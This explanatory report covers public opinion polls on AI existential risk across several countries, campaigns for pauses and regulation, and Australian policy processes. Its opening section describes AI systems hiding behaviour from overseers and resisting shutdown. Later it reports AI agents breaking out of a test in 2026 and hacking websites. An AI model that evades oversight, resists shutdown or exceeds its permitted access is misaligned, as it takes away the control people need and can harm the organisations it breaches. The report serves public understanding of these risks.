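# Public Opinion on AI Existential Risk and Citizen Campaigns for AI Safety

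## What is AI existential risk, and why would governments heed public opinion on it?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss includes futures in which people survive but no longer have any real say over what happens to them. Catastrophic risk is a broader term for the risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, that need not end humanity. Before 2023, the subject mostly concerned researchers, AI companies and a few charities. Since then, polls in many countries have found that large shares of the public worry about it, and citizen groups have tried to get laws passed in response. Their success depends partly on how strong the case for worry is and partly on when governments act on what voters think.

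### How AI might end humanity

Most accounts of how AI could cause human extinction involve either people losing control of AI systems more capable than themselves or people using AI to cause mass death.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments started after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, for instance by hiding its behaviour from overseers, carrying out long plans and resisting attempts to stop it. It would also need a tendency to use that ability against people's wishes. Finally, people would have to deploy it where it could do damage, for example with access to cloud computers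 or permission to move money.

An AI system could develop this tendency even though no company sets out to build a machine that defies it, because developers train AI systems and cannot fully predict what a system will learn. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Researchers call a system misaligned when its goals conflict with what its makers or users intend. A misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, might conceal its actions and resist shutdown. Human survival would then depend on whether the system's goals happened to allow it.

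Misuse requires only a person who wants to kill on a huge scale and an AI that helps. The usual example is a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such a weapon. An engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe, but a pandemic counts as existential only if it kills everyone or leaves the survivors unable to recover.

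Experts disagree widely about the odds. Some think extinction is plausible, while others argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known researchers' estimates of the probability of doom, which range from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It also notes that some researchers put the figure at effectively zero. The list draws on secondary sources, including a campaign group's website, and the people on it do not all define doom the same way or consider the same period.

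*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that, by 2100, AI kills more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The forecasters disagreed partly about how governments would respond, as some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before a catastrophe on this scale.

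*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review of tests on AI models, finds only weak direct evidence for loss-of-control scenarios. It attributes this to immature testing methods and cautions against treating the result as proof of low risk. Governments therefore have to choose before the science is settled. Early rules may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed. Voters have as good a claim as engineers to be heard on how much risk to accept in the meantime.

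### How the idea reached the public

The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised concerns about losing control of machines decades ago. The idea became mainstream news in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the time writing shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. If the companies could not arrange a pause quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. It warned of propaganda, lost jobs, and nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace us. The letter drew 31,810 signatures and gave later campaigners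 their main demand, a pause. The term now usually means halting the development of more powerful models until developers meet stated safety conditions.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a much shorter text. Its single sentence said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted a preamble explaining that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, that the wider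 public "deserves to know what the stakes are", Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*.

Unlike the letter, the statement made no demand of companies, which helps explain why the heads of companies building such systems could sign it. Its single sentence was also convenient to use as a survey question. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters polled by YouGov agreed with it. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey run by students, as did 93% of the audience at a public talk in March 2026, whom Kestin and Soares asked before the talk began. The statement calls reducing the risk a priority but gives no probability of extinction and proposes no policy, so a person can agree with it while thinking extinction very unlikely or opposing a pause.

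### From opinion to policy

Campaigners count on public opinion to change policy in several steps. People hold an opinion, and the issue becomes more salient, meaning more important to them relative to other issues. Some of them then act, by writing to a legislator or joining a march, and legislators notice and change policy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which argues for mobilising the public on AI, relies on the same sequence, in which greater salience creates what it calls "policy demand".

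Any step between public opinion and government action can fail. People may not hold their opinions firmly. At the Harvard talk, about an hour of argument and questions led nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject to raise their estimate of the risk, and views that shift so easily may shift back. Even people with firm opinions may not consider the issue important. When Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

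Salience can change fast, though. In March 2014, only 13% of British adults listed Europe among their top three concerns for the next election, but within a few years membership of the European Union was the defining issue of British politics. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), who give this example in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, conclude that politicians, campaigners, scandals and crises make issues salient, and that no issue is salient by nature.

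Concern may also fail to produce action. Trippenbach and colleagues found that web searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the headlines of 2023 and after, and they see no sign of mass mobilisation. If people do act, politicians have to be able to tell what they want. According to *Why does public opinion sometimes but not always affect policy making*, a piece on the political science blog The Loop, opinion counts only if the issue is salient, but agreement among citizens matters as well. When most people care and most want the same thing, politicians who hope for re-election have to respond, which the piece calls "loud politics". A public that wants AI made safe but disagrees about how to do it sends a weaker signal. Legislators may also understand what the public wants and still do nothing, because companies object or other bills come first.

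The political scientist Culpepper holds that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", a formula quoted by Morgan and Ibsen. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) explains this by the public's limited attention. Voters can influence a government only when it thinks they are watching, and they watch through the media. On other issues, ministers and officials work with the organised interests that turn up. Business does well there because governments need its technical expertise and hardly anyone outside is checking. Once the public starts to care, business becomes one voice among many, and politicians worry about seeming to favour it.

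After the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001 and its managers' pay became public, Swiss campaigners gathered the 100,000 signatures needed for a popular vote on executive pay. Business opposed the measure, but 67.9% of voters approved it in March 2013. Business can also win when an issue attracts public attention. Swiss business leaders defeated a proposal to increase inheritance tax by warning that investors would leave, and German banks won looser capital rules by persuading other firms and trade unions that strict ones would cut off credit to small companies. AI companies could make similar arguments about jobs and investment.

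A more basic doubt is whether public opinion usually affects policy at all. Older reviews concluded that it has a substantial effect, which is larger on salient issues. *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024) reviews articles from 68 journals between 2000 and 2020 that estimated the effects of both public opinion and advocacy by interest groups and social movements. Most often, neither influenced policy. The review cautions that the articles rarely address whether their cases are typical, and that better measurement might reveal larger effects. Still, it is reasonable to start by expecting that most campaigns on most issues will not change policy, and a majority in a poll is weak evidence that a campaign on AI risk will.

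### Inside and outside lobbying

Advocacy groups try to influence government policy in two ways. In inside lobbying, they try to persuade decision-makers privately through meetings, briefings, submissions and testimony. In outside lobbying, they put public pressure on decision-makers through letters from constituents, petitions, media work, protests and elections.

An Australian parliamentary inquiry in 2026 attracted both inside and outside efforts. The Australian Academy of Science's *Data centres alone won't make Australia an AI nation* describes an inside effort, in which the Academy made a submission, had one of its fellows testify, supported mandatory safety requirements and offered its experts to help the government get the details right. The outside effort was a petition on the website of GetUp, an Australian campaigning organisation, that publicly addressed the inquiry's only independent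 member. It said a genuine inquiry would allow more than 16 working days for submissions, and suggested that the two major parties had probably settled the findings already.

An inside lobbyist needs access and something officials lack, usually knowledge, while an outside campaign needs many supporters, or at least the appearance of them. *Affluence, congruence and lobbying success in EU climate policy*, a study of six policy issues, found that groups did better when they had more money and when their position matched public opinion. Money also helped groups make use of favourable opinion, but only up to a point. Public support is one of the few assets that citizen groups with small budgets can bring to a meeting.

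### The Australian institutions

In Australia the person to persuade is usually a minister, a member of parliament who runs a department and answers for its policy. The government holds office with the support of the House of Representatives, the lower house, but bills must also pass the Senate, where it often lacks a majority. This gives influence to the crossbench, the independents and minor parties who sit between government and opposition, as defined in the Parliamentary Education Office's *What is the crossbench and who sits there?* In most Senates since the 1970s, crossbenchers have decided whether bills passed when the two big blocs disagreed, according to *Power sharing governments in Australia* (2024), a study by the Australia Institute, a think tank. Crossbenchers can also introduce bills, but need votes from the larger parties to pass them. Day to day, they rely on speeches, questions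 to ministers and committee work.

Parliamentary committees take written submissions, question witnesses and recommend what the government should do. Joint committees have members from both houses. The Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence sat in 2024. The Parliament of Australia's *Terms of reference* for the committee covered the technology's opportunities as well as risks such as bias, discrimination and error. The crossbench had two seats on the committee, held by a Greens senator, who was deputy chair, and an independent. The Australian Government (2026) did not respond to the committee's reports until March 2026.

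The inquiry that the Academy and the petitioners addressed moved much faster. Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) record in *From patchwork to playbook* that both houses set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026. The committee sent early advice to the prime minister on 12 October, and on 10 November the government announced a plan for mandatory safety requirements and a regulator to enforce them. The committee's final report made 46 recommendations. The law firm Piper Alderman points out in *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) that none of them changes the law by itself, because the government still has to act and parliament still has to legislate.

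Citizens can also answer a public consultation, in which a department publishes a discussion paper and invites comments. Australia's industry department ran one on AI from 1 June to 4 August 2023. It received 510 submissions, about one for every 50,000 Australians, and individuals wrote just over a third of those it published. Another 345 people joined an online town hall, and the department and ministers held smaller roundtables. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared this consultation with others in the United States and Colombia. They credit Australia with wider outreach and with a published response in January 2024 that linked concerns to measures, including a temporary group of expert advisers. But they do not call any of the three governments responsive, because none of them really changed its policies in response to the comments.

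## How many people think AI could destroy humanity, and what do they want done?

In September 2026, between 55% and 65% of adults in each of six Western countries said advanced AI carries at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and about half wanted to pause its development. Far fewer people call extinction likely. Much larger majorities support milder measures, such as making AI companies meet independent safety standards. Most of these attitudes predate that month's alarming news. In the United States, about as many people worried about human extinction in spring 2026 as in spring 2023.

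### The polls of September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. Within a few months, agents from major technology firms had breached the websites of private companies, research institutions and several government agencies, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026).

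On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that self-improving AI systems could escape human control. Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, think the resignation may be a turning point in the politics of AI regulation. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call. President Donald Trump dismissed the risk of extinction as a hoax on 14 September, the French technology site Clubic reported.

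From 13 to 15 September, the London firm Public First polled more than 2,000 adults online in each of six countries for the news organisation Politico, asking them to rate the risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, from no risk to almost certain. Of the 2,064 Americans, 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). These groups total 63%, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Across all six countries, an average of 12% thought destruction almost certain, and in each country between 22% and 33% thought the risk very low or nonexistent, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

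Other pollsters ran surveys within days. CBS and YouGov surveyed 2,051 US adults from 16 to 18 September and found that most worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

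Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest level of concern about human survival. In its poll of US adults, run from 24 to 27 September, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Only 11% were not concerned at all.

People who worry that AI could threaten humanity's survival don't necessarily expect it to. The US magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 how likely humanity was to go extinct because of AI, and 27% called it likely (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). That share is closer to the 37% of Americans who gave one of Public First's two most pessimistic answers than to the 63% in the headlines. Perhaps a third of Americans think AI will probably destroy humanity or has a serious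 chance of doing so, and roughly another third think the possibility deserves some concern.

### The trend since 2023

Results vary so much between questions that a trend is visible only where a pollster has repeated the same one. YouGov has repeatedly asked US adults how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 respondents were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). YouGov noted that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people.

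Concern then fell and recovered. YouGov (2023) found 43% concerned in November 2023, and MarketingProfs reported that a survey of 1,110 adults at the end of 2024 found only 36%. The share was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June, according to YouGov (2025). It was 45% in YouGov's (2026) survey of 1,099 adults, run from 31 March to 2 April.

| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
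| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

The margin of error in the recent rounds is about four points, so the dip and the recovery are probably real, but the one-point difference between the first round and the latest is too small to be meaningful. Fear of extinction was about as common after three years of rapid progress in AI as it was at the start.

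Gallup (2026) found the same pattern on a broader question. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

The large shift in opinion came earlier, around the launch of ChatGPT. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The share who are more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. YouGov (2023) also found a shift in Britain. Asked to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 17% of Britons chose robots or AI, up from 7% in February 2022 and 5% in 2016. No other cause was chosen more often in 2023 than in February 2022.

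Polls that repeated earlier questions show little sign of a jump in concern about AI in September 2026. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. In late September, after the resignation and the warnings, 53% said so. Reuters and Ipsos found that the share who think AI is having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, the highest since they began asking in March, but the poll has a margin of error of three points. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry after the week's warnings.

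These questions concern AI's effects in general. YouGov's latest poll on human extinction predates the summer's break-ins, so fear of extinction in particular may have risen since. The 73% in the September poll doesn't prove this, because a similar question got a similar answer three years earlier. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that in July 2023, three in four Democrats and the same share of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. YouGov interviewed the 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution.

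Most Americans also thought AI was moving too fast well before September. Polling by the Economist and YouGov found that 71% thought so in a poll published in mid-May (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026) and 65% around the end of that month (YouGov, 2026). A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published on 8 October, found 64% (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The interviews for that poll took place from 24 to 28 September, too soon to tell whether the month's news had any lasting effect.

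### Who worries most

Fear of extinction crosses party lines in the United States. In YouGov's spring survey, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned about the end of the human race. Independents were the least concerned, at 38%, though 22% were unsure. Public First found a somewhat larger gap in September, when 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. In each group, 17% thought destruction almost certain, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), while 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters called the risk significant.

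Democrats and Republicans disagree more about the pace of development. In the Associated Press poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, a gap of 22 points. Around the end of May, YouGov had found a gap of only five points, with Democrats at 71% and Republicans at 66%. Republicans may have followed Trump, who spent September arguing against a slowdown, but the pollsters' different methods could also explain the difference.

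In France, Clubic's breakdown by party shows similar support for a pause across the political spectrum. Support was 55.8% among intended voters for the left-wing New Popular Front, 50.6% among supporters of the centrist Ensemble and 48.4% among supporters of the far-right National Rally.

Men and women in the United States are about equally likely to fear extinction from AI, at 45% and 46% in YouGov's spring survey. Men and women differ more in their other feelings about AI and in the risks they would accept for it. Men were more positive about AI than women in all nine countries of a survey that Social Europe described. Half of French men but only 31% of French women told Public First that their country should keep up in AI even if that meant taking risks.

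Differences by age are less clear. In the spring, YouGov found that 43% of adults under 30 and 44% of those 65 and over were concerned about extinction. Early polls in 2026 found older people more uneasy about the pace of AI. Fox News reported that voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to think AI was moving too quickly. By late September the Associated Press had found the reverse, with 70% of adults under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 or over saying development was too fast. Younger people may have changed their minds, since Pew Research Center found that concern has kept rising among Americans under 30 but levelled off among older Americans after 2023.

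This fear persists among people familiar with AI. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a US advocacy group, calls the Politico results a classic technology panic and expects fear to fade as people gain experience. Many still have little, as at least a third of adults in each of the six countries except Spain rarely or never use AI. But only 4.8% of French people aged 18 to 24 never use it, and 55.3% of that age group want a pause, the highest share of any age group. At the end of 2024, Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were more concerned about extinction than the general public (49% to 36%).

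Chilson's argument fits general attitudes better. In June 2025, YouGov found that 51% of Americans who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive effect on society, while 27% expected a negative one. Among all Americans, 47% expected a negative effect. But frequent users may have taken up AI because they already liked it.

More than half of Germans and Spaniards saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, though they were clearly less likely to do so than the Americans, British, Canadians and French. Support for a pause across the six countries ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

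All six of those countries are rich and Western, and most of the world seems to feel more positive about AI. That same month, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked. Gallup's question wasn't about extinction, and people can like a useful product while fearing what its successors might do. Still, the Politico results may not hold in places like Lagos or Jakarta.

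### Rogue AI or people misusing it

When Quinnipiac University asked Americans to choose which worried them more, 52% picked people using AI to harm humanity and 33% picked autonomous AI agents doing harm. The order was the same in the CBS poll a week earlier. Campaigners who warn mainly about AI escaping control are therefore focusing on the threat that worries most of the public less.

That poll made people choose between misuse and loss of control, so it doesn't show how many fear both. In the same week, about 80% of Americans told the Associated Press that it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure AI stays under human control. Since 80% and 52% add up to well over 100%, many of the 52% who named misuse as the greater danger must also care about control.

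Misuse also includes many harms short of mass killing. In the spring, 63% of Americans were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 56% about political propaganda and 44% about harmful weapons, according to YouGov. Only 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race. Some of the 52% probably had scams and fake videos in mind rather than an engineered pandemic. By comparison, 57% were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, a milder and more familiar version of losing control.

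### Pausing, slowing and regulating

Support shrinks as the proposed measure becomes more drastic. The September polls offered Americans these choices:

| Pollster | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Require independent safety standards, even if they slow development: 86% | Oppose the requirement: 9% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Developing AI safely matters more: 73% | Staying ahead of the world matters more: 23% |
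| Reuters/Ipsos | A slowdown would be good: 55% | A slowdown would be bad: 13% |
| Public First | Pause development to reduce risks: 48% | Continue for the benefits: 31% |

Quinnipiac also gave respondents four options for what US companies should do about the pace of AI development. Slowing down was the most popular, with 47%, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety. The remaining 23% chose one of the two other options or had no opinion. The 30% is well below the 48% who favoured a pause when Public First offered only pausing or continuing. Some people who choose a pause over continuing would probably prefer a slowdown. The CBS pollsters likewise concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

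Earlier polls also found that most voters wanted slower or more careful AI development, long before the heads of AI companies asked for a slowdown. In the July 2023 survey, 72% of voters preferred slowing AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reported that in December 2025, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

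Neither of the September questions about pausing or stopping mentions superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that month to ban its development, which differs from pausing all advanced models. A voter might support the ban and still want better chatbots, or support a pause but expect companies to resume once the systems are safe. The 48% is therefore a poor estimate of support for a ban and could be too high or too low.

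People in the six countries also disagree about what they would give up for safety. Around 53% of Britons and Canadians would accept their country falling behind others if its AI were safer and more responsible, while 42.6% of the French would accept this and 40.2% would not. Irtafax reported that nearly half of Trump voters said the United States should not fall behind, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. Governments that resist a pause usually cite competition with China or the United States, so they would present voters with this choice between safety and keeping up.

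Regulation is popular in a wider range of countries. In the spring of 2024, majorities in all 11 countries that Sacchi and Buzzelli surveyed wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, which produces text and images. Support ranged from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. Demand for strict rules on AI at work also depended on its effect on jobs. It was highest when AI cut jobs without raising firms' profits, and dropped sharply when AI created new jobs as well as cutting them.

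People can approve of regulation without having to give anything up, so Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made them choose between kinds of regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals and picked the one they preferred from each pair. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these three features to measure how much each one affected the choice.

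Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that favoured innovation. This effect was roughly four times that of either other feature. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and more modest in India. In China it pointed the same way but was too small to be statistically significant. Left-right ideology made no difference to the choices, while people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable cared more about safety.

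Germans were less inclined than most of their neighbours to think AI might destroy humanity, but their preference for safety over innovation was among the strongest. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, so safety in their experiment meant protection from threats such as surveillance, job losses and weapons without human control. People can want strict rules for those reasons without thinking about extinction.

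Respondents agreed less on who should make the rules. Chinese, German, British and American respondents preferred governments to companies, Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation by companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. International rules were more popular than national ones in five of the seven countries. The exceptions were China and the United States, whose companies lead the field. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. This is a problem for campaigners who want a global treaty, which would need both governments.

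Americans who want AI regulated do not necessarily trust anyone to do it. Three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University, and a Fox News poll found that 63% of voters lack faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In the Associated Press poll, 23% of adults said the Democrats would handle AI better, 21% said the Republicans and 39% said neither.

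## What do Australians think about the dangers of AI?

About two-thirds of Australians think the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, up from about half in 2024. Only a quarter see a risk of AI causing human extinction within 20 years, and about a third have called extinction within 50 years at least moderately likely. Australians are among the most wary people in the world about AI in general, but when asked to describe its biggest risk in their own words, they most often name job losses.

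### The 2024 survey of catastrophic risks

The Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA) covers catastrophe and extinction in more depth than the usual polls. The University of Queensland and the research group Ready Research designed it, and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund paid for it. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity.

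Between 18 January and 5 February 2024, 1,141 adults from a commercial survey panel answered online, with quotas for gender, age group and state. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how each type of Australian, such as young women in Victoria with a degree, would answer, and weighted each estimate by the number of such people in the 2021 census. This method can make up for a shortage of young men in the sample, for example, but not for differences in outlook between people who join survey panels and otherwise similar people who don't.

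Australian respondents considered AI the third most likely cause of human extinction, behind nuclear war and climate change but ahead of pandemics and asteroids. About one in three thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within the next 50 years. *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024) reported that 80% said preventing catastrophic risks from advanced AI should be a global priority. The question took its wording from the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement.

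Since only a third thought extinction moderately likely or more, nearly half of Australians must have supported the priority without holding the fear.

Respondents also picked their top three priorities for the Australian government from a list. The most popular was preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI". At least a quarter also chose each of the following:

- requiring audits of AI models before release
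- making AI companies liable for harm
- preventing human extinction
- reducing job losses
- making sure people know when AI has produced something

The most popular option could include a cyberattack on a hospital or a failed power grid. Extinction was a separate option, and fewer people chose it. The result therefore supports action on large-scale harm in general, but is weaker evidence of how many Australians want their government to concentrate on human survival.

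Noetel and colleagues report that 86% of respondents wanted a new government body for AI, similar to the one that regulates medicines, and two-thirds would support a six-month pause in AI development. But more respondents supported developing AI (about four in ten) than opposed it (three in ten), and they were evenly divided on whether it would do more good or harm.

### The comparison with aviation

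In the next round of the survey, 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, argues that AI falls short of this standard by a factor of at least 4,000. The article does not name the survey's funder. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the technical report to 26 November 2025, so respondents answered before the break-ins by AI agents and the warnings of 2026.

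Noetel's article omits the full calculation, but its figures are enough to reconstruct most of it. The calculation uses aviation's actual record as the risk the public would accept. Flying carries a one-in-30-million risk of death per flight and kills about 150 people a year. Multiplying 150 by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year from AI. This matches the article's comparison to five Dreamliners crashing every day, if each carries about 330 people.

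The 600,000 are expected deaths, meaning the number of people a catastrophe would kill multiplied by the chance that it happens. Noetel cites forecasters with strong records in prediction tournaments, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. The factor of 4,000 appears to be based on the 2% figure. Over 75 years, 600,000 deaths a year add up to 45 million. At a 2% chance, a catastrophe would have to kill 2.25 billion people on average to produce that total, or a little over a quarter of humanity. The average could be that high if most of the possible catastrophes killed a tenth of the world's people and the rest killed everyone.

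The ratio of expected deaths from AI to annual deaths from aviation rises in proportion to both the chance and the death toll. AI researchers and company heads put the chance between 2% and 25%. Noetel puts the ratio at 30,000 for AI experts, which would correspond to a 15% chance with the same average toll. The table shows the ratio under other assumptions, for a world of 8 billion people.

| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | It kills 800 million | It kills 2.25 billion | It kills everyone |
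|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,400 | 4,000 | 14,000 |
| 12% | 8,500 | 24,000 | 85,000 |
| 25% | 18,000 | 50,000 | 178,000 |

So 4,000 is only one of many defensible answers, but nearly all of them are very large. With an average death toll of 2.25 billion, AI would be as safe as aviation only if the chance of catastrophe by 2100 were about one in 200,000. Researchers who think the risk is effectively zero may believe the chance is that low, but even the lower of the two median estimates from experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 study was 2%.

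The comparison to daily plane crashes is misleading about timing, however. People die in air accidents every year, while the deaths from AI are an average over 75 years for an event that may never happen. The article calls this the risk Australians currently face, although its estimates run to 2100.

It is also doubtful that the public would reject any risk greater than aviation's. Few people know how rarely airliners crash, and many of the 94% may simply have meant that AI should be very safe. In the same survey, half of respondents would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, but about half did not refuse. On the assumptions behind the 4,000 figure, a 1% risk is 2,000 times aviation's. More than four in ten respondents must therefore have expected AI to be as safe as an airliner without ruling out a far larger risk in return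 for those benefits.

Most respondents (80%) supported delaying advanced AI by ten years if that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. This is better evidence of caution than the 94%, because respondents had to accept a delay in exchange for lower risk. But the question supplied both risk figures, and people who doubt either one might see less reason to wait.

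Much of this caution comes from distrust. According to Noetel, only 23% of Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. When they had to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. 72% said the government should put managing risks ahead of driving innovation.

### How opinion has changed

The best evidence of a trend comes from the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank that commissions an annual poll on Australians' views of the world. The institute first asked about AI's risks and benefits in 2024, when 52% thought the risks to society outweighed the benefits, according to Neelam's *Artificial intelligence*. The institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 64% thought so in March 2026, and that the share who thought the benefits were greater had fallen from 45% to 34%.

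*Poll 2026* (Lyons-Jones, 2026) draws on a sample of 2,013 adults from a panel that the Social Research Centre recruits at random by telephone or address, whereas most online surveys rely on volunteers. The margin of error was about 2.2 points, so chance cannot explain the 12-point rise. The change was similar across age groups, income levels and education levels.

Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reported that the share had reached 65% by November, up one point since March, which is too small a rise to mean anything. Most of the shift in Australian opinion therefore came before the summer's break-ins and September's warnings about extinction, much as it did in the United States. But the question covers every kind of risk, so it would not show whether people who already disliked AI for taking jobs had also begun to fear for their lives.

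Roy Morgan, an Australian polling company, has texted Australians a yes-or-no question about whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades". *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems* (2023) reports that 20% of 1,481 people said yes in August 2023. Roy Morgan ran that poll with the Campaign for AI Safety, an association that wants governments to ban the development of dangerous AI. *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), which names no outside client, reports that 25% of 3,543 adults said yes in October 2025.

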